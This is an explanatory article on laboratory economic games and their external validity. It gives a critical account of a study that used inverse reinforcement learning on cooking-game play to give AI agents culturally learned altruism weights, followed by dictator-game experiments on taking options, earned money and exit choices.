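# Laboratory economic games as a source of values for AI: do they predict real giving and helping?

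## Economic games, external validity and learned values

An economic game is an experiment in which people make choices, usually about real money, that affect what somebody else receives. Economists and psychologists use such games to study prosocial behaviour, meaning behaviour that benefits others, whatever the motive. The players are usually strangers, anonymous to one another, and the experimenter pays them according to the outcome, so a player who wants to look generous has to give up money. Researchers use the choices to infer social preferences, which are the weights a person places on what others receive and on how equal the outcome is.

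Some AI researchers now also use recorded play from economic games to infer how much weight people give to others, and then build that weight into an artificial agent. Whether this is sensible depends partly on what the games measure and partly on how well play in a laboratory predicts giving and helping elsewhere.

### The four games

Four games account for much of the research. The examples below follow the rules of the £10 versions used in Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez's *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (2015).

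In the dictator game, one player receives £10, decides how much to give to another player, and keeps the rest. The recipient must accept the split, so a dictator who cares only about money gives nothing.

The ultimatum game lets the responder veto the proposer's offer. If the proposer offers £2 out of £10 and the responder accepts, the proposer keeps £8. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, and a proposer who expects this offers as little as possible.

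In the trust game, a sender starts with £10 and sends, say, £4 to a receiver. The experimenter triples it, so the receiver gets £12 and may return any part. If the receiver returns £6, the sender finishes with £12 and the receiver with £6. A purely selfish receiver returns nothing, so a sender who expects this sends nothing, even though sending the full £10 would have turned it into £30.

In one version of the public goods game, four players with £10 each decide simultaneously how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. If everyone contributes everything, the pot grows from £40 to £80 and each player takes £20. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, each player receives £15 from the pot, and the one who kept their £10 leaves with £25. A player's payoff is e − g + βG, where e is the starting sum, g the player's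 own contribution, G the total contributed and β what each player gets back per pound contributed. The dilemma arises when β is below 1 but β times the number of players is above 1. Here β is 0.5, so each pound contributed returns 50p to the contributor and £2 to the group as a whole.

People rarely play these games as selfish players would, and researchers infer motives from the difference. The table shows typical play, as summarised by the economists Levitt and List (2007) in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, and the usual interpretation of each decision. The other motives that could explain each decision come mainly from *Measuring Social Preferences in Developing Economies* (Bartoš and Levely, 2023).

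| Decision | Typical play | Usual reading | Other possible motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator's gift | Over 60% give something; the average is about 20% of the sum | Altruism | Dislike of inequality, obedience to a norm |
| Proposer's offer (ultimatum) | Mostly 25–50% of the sum | Fairness | Fear of rejection, altruism |
| Responder's refusal (ultimatum) | Frequent for offers below 20% | Dislike of getting less than the other player | Wish to punish the proposer |
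| Sender's transfer (trust) | About half the starting sum | Trust | Altruism, taste for risk, wish to enlarge the total |
| Receiver's return (trust) | Nearly half of the transfer | Trustworthiness | Altruism, fairness |
| Contribution to the pot (public goods) | About half the starting sum in a single round | Cooperation | Altruism, dislike of inequality, norms of fairness |

Averages vary with the studies pooled. Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021), in *Economic Games*, cite an average of 30% for the dictator game, with roughly a third of dictators giving nothing and another third giving half or more. They also explain why a single choice seldom identifies a single motive. A dictator who wants equal outcomes gives £5, and one who wants the recipient to have as much as possible gives £10. But greed, spite and a wish to come out ahead all lead to a gift of zero, so the experimenter cannot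 tell them apart. Combining games helps to separate motives. If somebody offers £5 as a proposer but gives only £2 as a dictator, fear of rejection probably accounts for much of the difference.

### From recorded play to an AI agent

Recorded play becomes a training signal when a learning system uses it to determine how to update. Researchers record people's choices, fit a model of the chooser to those choices, and have an AI agent pick the action that scores highest under the model.

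In the simplest such model, a player values an outcome as their own money plus w times everyone else's money, where w is the altruism weight. In the public goods game above, an extra pound in the pot costs its contributor 50p and brings the other three players £1.50 between them, so contributing is worthwhile if 1.5w exceeds 0.5, or w is above one third. In the dictator game, each pound given costs the giver a pound and brings the recipient a pound, so giving requires a w above 1. A player with any w between one third and 1 would therefore contribute everything to the pot and give nothing as a dictator, so the two choices are consistent.

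Under this model a dictator gives everything or nothing, so to explain a gift of £3 the modeller has to add something else, perhaps a dislike of inequality, which changes the estimate of w. The estimate also depends on what players expect. A trust-game sender who expects nothing back must have a w above one third, because the receiver gets £3 for each pound sent, but a sender who expects to get back more than they sent could be entirely selfish. The transfer is recorded identically in both cases, so the value the agent learns depends on which expectation the modeller assumes.

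When behaviour consists of a long series of moves, researchers can use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). They assume that the behaviour tends to maximise a reward function, a rule that gives each situation a number, and infer that function from the recorded moves. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) applied IRL to a cooking game in which players could help a disadvantaged partner. Unlike a copy of the recorded moves, a reward function also ranks actions in situations nobody recorded, but any error in interpreting the players' behaviour affects those rankings too.

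How the data are used matters a good deal. Given a thousand dictator-game choices, one researcher might train a system to predict what the next dictator will give, and its forecasts would be right or wrong. Another might test a language model by putting it in the dictator's role and comparing its splits with the human ones, which leaves the model unchanged. A developer might instead use the choices to set a model's goals, fitting an altruism weight to them and building an agent that acts on it, possibly with other people's money.

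These uses can fail separately. If the thousand dictators were stingy, a forecast of their stinginess can still be accurate, but a developer who uses the same data gets a stingy agent. If a language model matches the human average, that doesn't show whether it would act the same way in another task, or whether anyone should want it to.

### What "external validity" can mean

External validity is the extent to which a result from one setting holds in another. Here, the first setting is the game and the second is life outside it. The term covers several questions that are easily confused.

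One question is whether a person who gives more than others in a dictator game also gives more to charity, or stops more often to help a stranger. To find out, researchers look for a lab–field correlation, which is the correlation across the same people between play in a game and a behaviour observed outside it. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez built their study around this comparison.

Predicting which groups help more is different from predicting which individuals do. Suppose one village contributes more than its neighbour in a public goods game and also keeps its shared well in better repair. The game results would then rank the villages correctly, but they might not predict which villagers help repair the well. Conversely, the results could identify the more helpful people within each village, while the difference between the village averages came from how each village understood the instructions.

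A third question is whether a cause has the same effect outside the laboratory. Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, quote Guala's definition, on which a result is externally valid if A causes B both in the experiment and in the other circumstances of interest. For example, if anonymity halves everyone's gifts both in the laboratory and at a church collection, the claim that anonymity lowers giving holds in both settings, whether or not the people who give most in the dictator game also give most at church.

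Kessler and Vesterlund distinguish the direction of an effect from its size. They use Falk and Heckman's framework, in which an outcome Y depends on causes X₁, X₂ and so on. For the size of X₁'s effect to carry over, Y must change in a straight line with X₁, and the effect must not depend on the other causes. The direction carries over under a much weaker condition, that increasing X₁ always moves Y the same way, whatever the other causes are. If anonymity cut gifts by £2 in a game and by 20p at a collection box, the laboratory result would still be right about the direction.

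One view is that most laboratory experiments need only the direction of an effect to hold outside the lab. Al-Ubaydli and List (2013), who are critics of laboratory experiments, agree in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics* that they are well suited to finding directions and poorly suited to estimating underlying parameters precisely. This is a problem for learning values from games, because an altruism weight is such a parameter. An agent deciding how much of a budget to spend on others needs to know the weight itself, not just that anonymity lowers it.

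### Levitt and List's model

Levitt and List offered a simple account of why behaviour in games might differ from behaviour elsewhere. They claimed no originality for its ingredients and used it to organise the discussion. It is best treated as a framework that yields predictions, which experiments can then bear out or not. A person choosing an action a receives utility

U(a, v, n, s) = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

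W is the part that comes from wealth, and it depends on the action and on the stakes, v. M is the moral part, the discomfort of doing something one thinks wrong or the satisfaction of doing right. It depends on the action's effect on other people, which grows with the stakes. It also depends on n, the strength of the social norms or laws against the action, and on s, the scrutiny the person is under. Both M and W can differ from person to person. In a choice between a stock fund and a bond fund, M plays no part and the person considers only wealth. In tipping, both parts matter. A traveller who will never return to a restaurant still leaves a tip, and probably a larger one if a client is at the table.

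Levitt and List predict that when scrutiny (s) falls, the moral penalty for selfish choices shrinks and people move towards the action that pays them most. Their prediction for stakes (v) is weaker. They usually expect people to give wealth more weight relative to fairness as stakes rise, but they allow exceptions because the moral penalty can rise too. For example, people forgive shoplifting more readily than the embezzlement of millions.

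Levitt and List leave the form of M open, so the example here is made up. Suppose a dictator gives away a share x of a stake v, and the moral penalty is c(½ − x)², which is zero for an equal split and grows as the gift shrinks. The number c represents the combined pressure of norms and scrutiny. If the wealth term is v(1 − x), the dictator's best choice is x = ½ − v/(2c), or zero if that is negative. With a stake of £10 and a c of 25, the dictator gives 30%, or £3. If removing the audience halves c, the gift falls to £1. If c stays at 25 but the stake rises to £20, the dictator gives £2, a tenth of the total. If c doubles along with the stake, however, the share stays at 30%. The effect of higher stakes therefore depends on the form of M, and economists have proposed others. Levitt and List mention a model by Rabin in which concern for fairness disappears at high enough stakes, and one by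 Ledyard in which stakes don't affect contributions.

In the example, the same dictator, with the same M, gives £3 under observation and £1 in private. A system that learns an altruism weight from the £3, with no term for scrutiny, will count the effect of the audience as concern for the recipient.

Scrutiny and stakes are two items on a longer list. According to Levitt and List, the laboratory differs from ordinary life in these ways:

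- Participants know that somebody is recording and will later examine what they do.
- The experimenter can usually link each choice to a name, even when the players cannot identify one another.
- The wording of the instructions supplies a context, and participants bring another from their own lives. Somebody used to repeated dealings may play a one-off game as though their reputation were at risk.
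- The sums are often unlike those at issue in the setting of interest.
- Participants are mostly students who volunteered, while markets and professions select people by other routes.
- The rules allow few actions and little time. A dictator can only give or keep, whereas people outside can avoid a request altogether, take from others, or help with their time instead of their money. A session lasts about an hour; a job lasts for years.

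Levitt and List think many of these differences make people look more prosocial in a game than they would be in an anonymous market with large sums at stake. They accept that people have social preferences, and they expect games to understate them in some settings. Parents acting in front of their children, for example, may face far more scrutiny than any experimenter could apply. Games between strangers who can barely communicate also leave out relationships with family, close friends and comrades-in-arms, where Levitt and List expect a great deal of altruism. But an observer will struggle to separate selfish from unselfish kindness in these relationships, because people who deal with each other repeatedly have selfish reasons to be kind.

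## How an AI learned a value for helping from a cooking game

Oliveira and colleagues, a team of computer scientists and psychologists, trained artificial agents on how people played a video game, then had the agents decide whether to give money away. The team doubts that one moral code for AI can suit every culture, and proposes that an AI system should learn values as a child does, by watching the people around it. They used altruism as their test case. Earlier research describes Latino Americans as more collectivist, on average, than White Americans, so the team expected the two groups to help at different rates in the game. They then asked whether agents trained on the two groups would differ in the same way.

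### The game

The team recruited 300 US adults online, 190 who described themselves as White and 110 as Latino. They all played a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which each player controls a chef in one half of a divided kitchen. A chef earns 10 points by putting three onions in a pot, fetching a bowl, filling it with soup and delivering it. Each round lasts 60 seconds, and both chefs' scores stay on the screen.

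The chef on the right has a longer walk to the onions. The chef on the left can spare them the walk by leaving an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the two halves, but this takes time they could use to make another soup. In rounds 1 and 3, participants played on the left, and whenever the other chef passed the bridge empty-handed, an exclamation mark appeared on it as a call for help. In round 2, participants played on the right. A random half had a partner who left onions for them, and the rest had a partner who never did.

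Participants did not know that their partner was a bot in every round. They received $2 for about ten minutes, however many soups they delivered, so they lost points by helping but no money. Unlike players in a dictator game, who face a single question and can think about it, they were busy with another task and had to interrupt it to help, as people often do outside the laboratory.

### How much people helped

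In round 1 the Latino participants shared 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and the White participants shared 0.14 (F = 11.81, P < 0.001). A gap this large would rarely arise by chance if the groups were the same, but the groups aren't very different. With 300 people in two groups, an F of 11.81 means that group membership accounts for 11.81/(11.81 + 298), or about 4%, of the variance in sharing, and the other 96% is variation among people in the same group.

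From the published averages and standard deviations, the gap between Latino and White participants is about 0.42 standard deviations (Cohen's d). *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the study, reports 0.40 and adds in a footnote that gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8% of the variance. If sharing followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen Latino participant would share more than a randomly chosen White participant about 62% of the time. This estimate is rough because the real distribution is lopsided. The standard deviations (0.28 and 0.21) are larger than the averages, so many people probably shared little or nothing while a few shared a lot.

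The measure also mixes generosity with skill. A player who shares one onion scores 1 if they deliver one soup, but only 0.25 if they deliver four.

Participants whose partner had helped them in round 2 shared about twice as many onions per soup in round 3 as in round 1 (F = 26.89, P < 0.0001). Those whose partner had not helped them showed no significant change (F = 0.61, P = 0.44), so making the long walk themselves does not seem to have made people more helpful. The difference between Latino and White participants was statistically significant only in round 1.

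One minute with a generous partner therefore changed people's sharing by a factor of about 2, while the two groups had differed by a factor of 1.7. Oliveira and colleagues trained their agents only on round 1. If they had used round 3, half of the players would have just played with a partner who helped them, and the agents would presumably have learned a higher value for helping from the same 300 people.

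The two samples also differed in gender, with women making up 77.9% of the White group and 51.8% of the Latino group. In their supplement, Oliveira and colleagues report that men shared about 10% more than women in round 1, which they describe as twice the difference between the cultural groups. The Latino group still shared significantly more when they controlled for age, gender and political orientation.

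It is unclear what the 10% is a percentage of. If it means 0.10 onions per soup, the share of men, which was 26 percentage points higher in the Latino group, would by itself produce a difference of roughly 0.026 onions per soup, or a quarter of the gap between the groups. Statistical controls can remove this effect from the comparison of people. But the agents learned from each group's play as recorded, so the Latino group's agent also learned whatever the extra men added to the group's average.

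Political orientation made a difference only among the participants whom the bot had helped. In that group, those on the left shared more in round 3 than those in the centre. Oliveira and colleagues calculate that they would need 205 people in each political group to rule out having missed an effect, but they had only 58 on the right.

### From recorded moves to a reward function

The researchers cut the round 1 recordings into short traces for training. A trace begins when a player picks up an onion and ends when the player drops it in their own pot or on the bridge. Of the 2,958 traces, 476 (16%) ended at the bridge. The researchers made four training sets from the traces: those of the Latino participants, those of the White participants, all the altruistic traces and all the non-altruistic ones. The last two sets are extremes for comparison with the two groups.

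These totals are hard to reconcile with the averages for sharing. The 2,482 onions that went into pots make at most 827 soups, so the players together shared at least 0.58 onions per soup, about three times the average across participants. The discrepancy may arise because an average of individual ratios can differ from a ratio of totals, and because a player who shared onions without finishing a soup has no ratio. Readers could check this with the public code and data.

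The next step was to find a reward function that would account for the traces. Many functions will do so for any behaviour. As Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out, a function that gives every situation a reward of zero makes all behaviour equally good, so it is consistent with whatever people did. They dealt with this by assuming that people choose paths at random, but with a strong tilt towards the better ones:

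P(path) ∝ exp(total reward along the path)

In the model, two paths with the same total reward are equally likely, and a path becomes exponentially more likely as its reward rises. Paths with lower rewards still have some probability, so the model can account for imperfect behaviour. Many probability distributions over the paths would match the recorded behaviour on average. "Maximum entropy" means using the one that adds no preferences beyond those needed for the match.

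The method has predicted behavior well. Ziebart and colleagues fitted it to the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and tested it on trips left out of the fitting. The predicted routes shared 79% of their distance with the routes the drivers took, compared with 72% for a model that chose the fastest route.

A made-up example with two paths shows how the learning works. A player holding an onion can share it by taking it to the bridge, for a total reward of B, or take it to the pot, for a total of C. The model's probability of sharing is then e^B/(e^B + e^C). If B and C both start at zero, the model predicts sharing half the time, but the players shared only 16% of the time. The learning rule changes each path's reward in proportion to how often players took that path minus how often the model predicted they would. For the bridge that is 0.16 − 0.50, so B falls, while C rises. After many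 small changes the prediction reaches 16%, so the difference is zero and the learning stops. C then exceeds B by ln(2482/476), or about 1.65.

The data determine only this gap. A B of 0 with a C of 1.65 fits the traces exactly as well as a B of 10 with a C of 11.65. Sharing is worth nothing under the first pair of values and 86% as much as cooking under the second. Any claim that a group values sharing at some fraction of cooking therefore depends on where the modeller sets zero.

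In the full game there are many situations, and the rule compares how often people and the model reach each of them. Ziebart and colleagues calculated the reward as a weighted sum of a situation's features. Oliveira and colleagues used a later version by Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who replaced the weighted sum with a neural network so that features could combine in more complicated ways. The training repeats five steps:

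1. The network assigns a reward to each situation.
2. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high total reward.
3. The program works out how often this behaviour leads to each situation.
4. It subtracts these visit counts from the visit counts in the human traces.
5. It passes the difference back through the network as an error signal. Situations that people reached more often than the agent gain reward, and situations that they reached less often lose it.

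Wulfmeier and colleagues tested their version on artificial problems with a reward function they had written themselves, so they could check the learned function against the correct one. Oliveira and colleagues could not do this for 300 human players, whose reward functions nobody knows. They could compare the agent's movements with the players', but a close match shows only that the learned reward function is one of the many that fit.

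The network also receives much less information about the kitchen than the players had. Its input is 18 numbers. Six give the agent's position relative to the onion store, the bridge and the stove, four give the direction it faces, and four mark its progress along the shortest path to the stove with an onion. The remaining four are yes-or-no values for whether there is an onion on the bridge, whether there are onions in the pot, whether the agent has an onion and whether the other chef has one. Oliveira and colleagues chose these inputs by rules of thumb and adjusted them based on training results.

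The inputs don't include the call for help, the scores or the other chef's longer walk. The researchers suggest that the reward functions may implicitly capture fairness as well as altruism, since the partner starts at a disadvantage. That seems hard to establish with these inputs, because they would look the same for a player who helps anybody and a player who helps only those worse off.

After training, both groups' reward functions gave a high value to onions in the pot, the game's stated goal. The function trained on Latino participants gave a higher value than the other group's function to an onion on the bridge and to the other chef holding an onion. A person can read these values directly because the inputs have plain meanings, which Oliveira and colleagues consider an advantage over large language models.

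Interpreting the values as concern for the partner takes a further step. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, analysed agents whose total reward is their own reward plus an altruism weight, λ, times the average reward of the others. They proved that an observer who watches only one group generally cannot determine what each agent wants for itself, even knowing λ. Watching each agent in two groups that behave differently enough resolves the ambiguity and lets the observer recover λ exactly.

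Villin and Dimitrakakis also simulated a kitchen with three slightly antisocial chefs who worked in pairs. They took a fixed number of recordings, either all from one pair or spread over all three pairs. Spreading them cut the error in the estimated altruism from 0.076 to 0.008, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. They then built new agents from what each method had learned and increased the agents' intended altruism. With a rival method that had seen only one pair, the agent's partner did no better as the intended altruism rose, and sometimes did worse.

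In round 1 of Oliveira and colleagues' study, all 300 players had the same bot as a partner in the same kitchen. A player who left an onion on the bridge may have wanted to help the other chef, felt pressed by the exclamation mark, or been curious about the bridge, and the traces do not separate these motives. Villin and Dimitrakakis's remedy is to vary the partners, which would be easy to try here. Their proof doesn't apply directly, because it assumes that agents know one another's rewards, and strangers in a one-minute game do not.

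### Comparing the agents in the kitchen

To compare the four reward functions, Oliveira and colleagues defined a Sharing Ratio. They took human paths that ended at the bridge and human paths that ended at the pot, rescaled the learned rewards to run from 0 to 1, and averaged them over the steps of each path:

Sharing Ratio = average reward on the sharing path / average reward on the cooking path

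If the steps towards the bridge average 0.3 and the steps towards the pot average 0.6, the ratio is 0.5. The rescaling sets zero by convention, because the traces don't determine where it should be.

As expected, the function trained on altruistic traces had the highest ratio, followed by the Latino, White and non-altruistic ones. The non-altruistic function still scored above zero because the two kinds of path share some rewarded situations, such as holding an onion. A University of Washington press release reported that the agent trained on Latino data gave away more onions. The article's main figures, however, are reward ratios, which measure how the function scores two kinds of path. The supplement adds an example of one agent sharing and the other cooking.

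The researchers then moved the players, counters and onion stores to make six new kitchens and applied the same reward functions without further training. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of the kitchens, more steps in two and about the same number in one. The Latino agent had the higher ratio in all six.

This shows the benefit of learning a reward function instead of copying moves, but it is a fairly easy test. Each new kitchen still has a bridge and a partner who can hold an onion, and the Latino reward function attaches more reward to both. The test also compares one agent with another, so it doesn't show whether people would share more or less when the bridge is further away.

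### From onions to money

The hardest test, which the team added after the preprint, replaces the kitchen with a task called "Keep or Donate". An agent starts with 5 units of money and its partner with 2. At every step, each loses 1 unit (with probability 0.8) or 2 units (with probability 0.2) to expenses. Every 6, 8 or 10 steps, the agent receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units and the partner receives 2. At each of 100 steps, the agent chooses to keep what it has or donate 1 unit.

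Under these rules, expenses average 1.2 units a step. The agent's income averages about 1.25 and the partner's about 0.25. The partner will keep running out unless the agent helps, and the agent has almost nothing to spare.

To apply the values learned in the cooking game to money, the researchers treated onions as one example of a resource. They used the learned value for "other agent has onion" as the value of the partner having money, and the value for "onions in pot" as the value of the agent itself having money. They then added a penalty of 1 whenever the agent's own balance reached zero, and used a learning algorithm to find the best policy for each agent under these rewards.

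The first two columns of numbers below are the weights that Oliveira and colleagues used, and the last column is calculated from them. An agent that runs out of money for one step loses a reward of 1 and gets a penalty of 1, so it is 2 worse off. If keeping the partner supplied for one step is worth w, the agent should accept up to a w/2 chance of running out.

| Training data | Weight on partner having money | Weight on having money itself | Risk of running out worth taking |
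|---|---|---|---|
| Non-altruistic traces | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| White participants | 0.08 | 1 | 4% |
| Latino participants | 0.27 | 1 | 13.5% |
| Altruistic traces | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The Latino agent donated more often than the White agent. This difference remained when the researchers doubled the length of the task and when they changed the odds of the larger expense. The agents also tended to donate more when they had plenty and the partner had run out.

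The learned weights differ more than the behaviour they came from. Latino participants shared 1.7 times as many onions per soup as White participants, but their group's weight of 0.27 is 3.4 times the White group's 0.08. This isn't necessarily an error, because learned rewards reflect the odds of taking one path over another, and rescaling changes their ratios again. It becomes a problem when the donation task uses the rescaled numbers as amounts to weigh against money. Group membership explained about 4% of the variance among people, but the task turns it into a threefold difference between two agents. Each agent also represents its group's average, so it doesn't capture the variation among the 110 Latino participants or the 190 White ones.

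The weights look odd in other games too. Contributing in the four-player public goods game from the previous section requires an altruism weight above one third, so the Latino and White agents would both contribute nothing, far less than people typically do. The 0.27 weight therefore can't be a general exchange rate between one's own money and other people's.

Several decisions made by hand also affect the result. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that they linked onions to money themselves and that handmade features can introduce bias. They matched "onions in pot" to the agent's own money, although another input, "agent has onion", seems the more literal counterpart. They left out the value for an onion on the bridge, which had also differed between the groups. They also chose the size of the penalty. With a penalty of 3 instead of 1, running out for a step would mean a loss of 4, and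 the risk worth taking would fall to 2% for the White agent and about 7% for the Latino one.

The agents' apparent attention to need comes partly from the design of the reward. The reward depends on whether each balance is above zero, not on how far above, so a donation immediately earns w only if the partner has run out of money. An agent with any positive w therefore has a reason to favour a partner with no money, whether or not the human players considered need.

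### What the authors conclude

The early public accounts of the study came from the university. Joseph (2025), in *Can Machines Learn Morality*, a feature for its College of Arts & Sciences, described altruistic responses as "far more pronounced" among the Latino participants, which overstates a difference that explains 4% of the variance. The psychologist Andrew Meltzoff, a co-author, was more careful and told Joseph that the work was only an initial "proof of concept". In the press release, the senior author, Rajesh Rao, said he expected the approach to scale with more data and suggested that a company could fine-tune a model on a culture's values before deploying it there.

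Oliveira and colleagues list seven limitations. They did not ask the players about their intentions or their beliefs about the other chef. They studied only two groups and one kind of helping, with inputs designed for one game. They do not know whether the method would work in complicated real situations, or how much data it would need there. The game offered one obvious way to be altruistic, whereas real choices often have no clear right answer. The stakes were low, and the researchers think that not paying players for soups may have exaggerated the difference between the groups.

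The last limitation they list, and the most important for the donation result, is that they did not have Latino and White participants play "Keep or Donate", so the agents' behaviour cannot be compared with people's. Oliveira and colleagues write that if people from the two groups donated differently from the agents trained on them, the agents would be culturally misaligned. They suggest that one narrow task may not capture a culture's values, and cite a study by Cronk in which Maasai men played the trust game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

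## How the options and the source of the money change dictator-game giving

The recordings from the cooking game show how players behaved when they could either share an onion or cook it. Economists have studied how much the options matter by changing the rules of the dictator game and counting how many people still give. Some small changes halve the number of givers, and others reduce it to almost zero.

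### The usual distribution of gifts

In the standard game, people most often give nothing or half. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, asked 40 students at Carnegie Mellon University to divide $10 in whole dollars with an anonymous fellow student. A third gave nothing, 30% gave half and nobody gave more. The rest gave amounts spread fairly evenly in between. The average gift was $2.40, though probably only about a fifth gave $2 or $3.

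These results are consistent with the averages in the first section. In *Dictator games*, Engel (2011) pooled the experiments from 131 papers to see which features of the game make people depart from the usual pattern of giving.

A common explanation for the gifts is that dictators care about how much the recipient gets, or about the gap between the two players. If that is all they care about, only the final amounts should matter. Someone who would choose to give $1 should still do so when the experimenter adds a meaner option, unless they prefer the new option.

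### When dictators can also take

List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, tested this with 167 dictators at the University of Maryland. Each student played one of four versions. In all of them, every player had $5, and each dictator had a further $5 to divide in 50-cent steps. In the first version the dictator could only give. In the second the dictator could also take $1 from the recipient, and in the third they could take up to $5. The fourth had the same options as the third, but both players first worked for their money. Negative transfers in the table show money taken from the recipient.

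| Version | Dictators | Gave something | Median transfer | Mean transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give only | 24 | 71% | $1.00 | $1.33 |
| Give, or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0 | $0.33 |
| Give, or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$4.50 | −$2.48 |
| Give, or take up to $5, with earned money | 47 | 6% | $0 | −$1.00 |

Adding the option to take a dollar halved the share of dictators who gave anything, even though they could still give any amount allowed in the first version. When dictators could take up to $5, only five of the 50 gave.

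Many people still didn't take everything. Nearly twice as many took $5 in the third version as took $1 in the second. List suggests that people may feel about as bad taking $5 as taking $1, so more of them are willing to do it for $5. But this can't explain why people give when taking is impossible, so he thinks they also feel bad about giving nothing.

Bardsley had already found that an option to take reduces giving, in an experiment published as *Dictator Game Giving* (2008). In the version most like List's, dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two. Engel's synthesis seemed to contradict both studies because it reported no statistically significant effect of the option to take. Zhang and Ortmann (2014) reanalysed the data and traced this to how Engel had coded the option. They found that the option reduced giving by a statistically significant and economically meaningful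 amount, and that the rest of Engel's results held up.

Some experiments describe the whole decision as taking, instead of just adding an option to take. The money starts with the recipient, and the dictator decides how much to remove. Recipients usually end up with more than in the ordinary game, about 35.5% of the money on average compared with 27.5%. Who starts with the money therefore affects the result even when the possible final splits are the same.

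### Why a fixed ranking of payoffs fails

Someone might give $1 in List's first version and nothing in the second. Giving $1 leaves the dictator with $9 and the recipient with $6, while giving nothing leaves the dictator with $10 and the recipient with $5. The first choice implies that the person prefers the $9/$6 split to the $10/$5 split. The second implies the reverse, because they could still have given $1. A reward function that depends only on the two amounts can't account for both choices, because it would have to rank each split above the other.

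Fitting a number to these choices shows what goes wrong in practice. Say a modeller assumes that the dictator values their own money minus k times the square of the gap between the players. After a gift of g, the dictator has 10 − g and the recipient has 5 + g, so the gap is 5 − 2g:

value = 10 − g − k(5 − 2g)²

The best gift is then g = 2.5 − 1/(8k). A gift of $1 implies k = 1/12, and a gift of nothing implies k = 1/20. A model fitted to the first version therefore predicts a $1 gift in the second, where the person gives nothing, and a model fitted to the second predicts no gift in the first, where the person gives $1. A compromise of k = 1/15 wrongly predicts a gift of about 60 cents in both.

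Unlike in the example, each of List's students saw only one version, so he could compare groups but could not observe any individual switching. A person could also have a fixed ranking that puts taking $1 first, giving $1 second and doing nothing last, but that would be odd, and the usual models of altruism and inequality aversion rule it out.

The maximum entropy method from the cooking study has a similar problem. Under its formula, adding an option lowers the probability of every old option by the same proportion, so the ratio of people who give to people who do nothing should stay the same. In List's first version, that ratio was 17 to 7, or about 2.4. In the second, his averages imply that roughly ten of the 46 dictators took the dollar, which leaves about 20 who did nothing and 16 who gave, a ratio of 0.8.

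The samples are small and the second ratio is an estimate. Still, it is surprising that the ratio fell. One would expect those who chose to take money to be mainly people who would otherwise have given nothing, which would have raised the ratio.

### Earned money

In the first three versions, the experimenter handed the dictators their money. In the fourth, both players earned their money by sorting and handling mail for a charity's fundraising campaign for 30 minutes. The dictator earned $10 and the recipient $5. Of the 47 dictators, 31 (66%) then neither gave nor took, three gave, and 13 took.

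The large group at zero is hard to explain with the simple altruism-weight model, which predicts that a dictator will either take or give as much as possible, depending on w. A dictator has a reason to stop at zero only if they think each player has some claim to what that player already holds.

*Hardnose the Dictator* (Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom, 2002) also found that dictators gave much less when they had earned the money. The study followed up on experiments by Hoffman and colleagues, in which about 40% of dictators shared even when the experimenter couldn't identify them. *Unearned endowment and charity recipient lead to higher donations* (Umer, Kurosaki and Iwasaki, 2022), a meta-analysis of laboratory dictator games, likewise found that people give less when they have earned the money, and that they give more when the recipient is a charity.

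Dictators give less when they have worked for their money, but List's dictators also took much less when both sides had earned theirs. Respect for earnings explains both results, because dictators who respect earnings would leave the recipient's $5 alone and keep their own $10. A modeller who sees only the smaller gifts might conclude that working for money makes people care less about others, but a lower altruism weight should also make dictators take more when they can.

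This distinction could matter for the agents in the cooking study too. The players had fetched their onions themselves, while the agent in "Keep or Donate" receives a salary whatever it does. It is unclear whether the players thought of the onions as earned. But the reward function had no input for how anyone got their resources, so it could not have learned to treat earned and unearned resources differently.

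### Leaving quietly and choosing not to look

Some dictators will pay to get out of the game. After the 40 students at Carnegie Mellon had chosen their gifts, but before the recipients had heard about the game, Dana and colleagues offered each dictator $9 to leave instead. If the dictator left, the recipient would get nothing and never learn that there had been money to share.

Eleven of the 40 dictators took the $9, although on payoffs alone none of them should have. A selfish dictator could keep $10 by playing, and one who cared about the recipient could keep $9 and give away $1.

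The researchers then repeated the experiment with 21 dictators, nine of whom left. Another 24 dictators played a private version, in which any gift would reach the recipient as an unexplained extra payment for an earlier task, and only one left. Both groups had the same exit offer, so a wish to please the experimenter or a dislike of making choices can't easily explain the difference. The groups differed in whether the recipient would know that somebody had decided how much to give them.

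Over the two standard versions, 17 of the 43 dictators who had planned to give something left the recipient with nothing. To account for this, Dana and colleagues adapted a model of tipping by Battigalli and Dufwenberg:

value = X − m − α|μ − m|

Here X is the starting sum, m is the gift, and μ is what the dictator thinks the recipient expects. The number α measures how much the dictator minds falling short of that expectation. Suppose X is $10, μ is $5 and α is 0.5. Keeping everything is then worth 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, which is better than giving $5 but worse than leaving the game with $9. This dictator would therefore pay $1 to avoid playing, but would give nothing if they had to play.

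If α is above 1, the dictator gives the expected $5 and keeps $5, but would do better by leaving with $9. The formula therefore implies that anyone who gives more than $1 only to meet expectations should take the exit, but 26 of the 43 givers stayed. Some of them presumably wanted the recipient to have the money, and Dana and colleagues accept that some people do. Even in the private version, 13 of the 24 dictators gave something. The average gift was $1.79, compared with $2.67 in the same study's standard version, though the difference could be due to chance.

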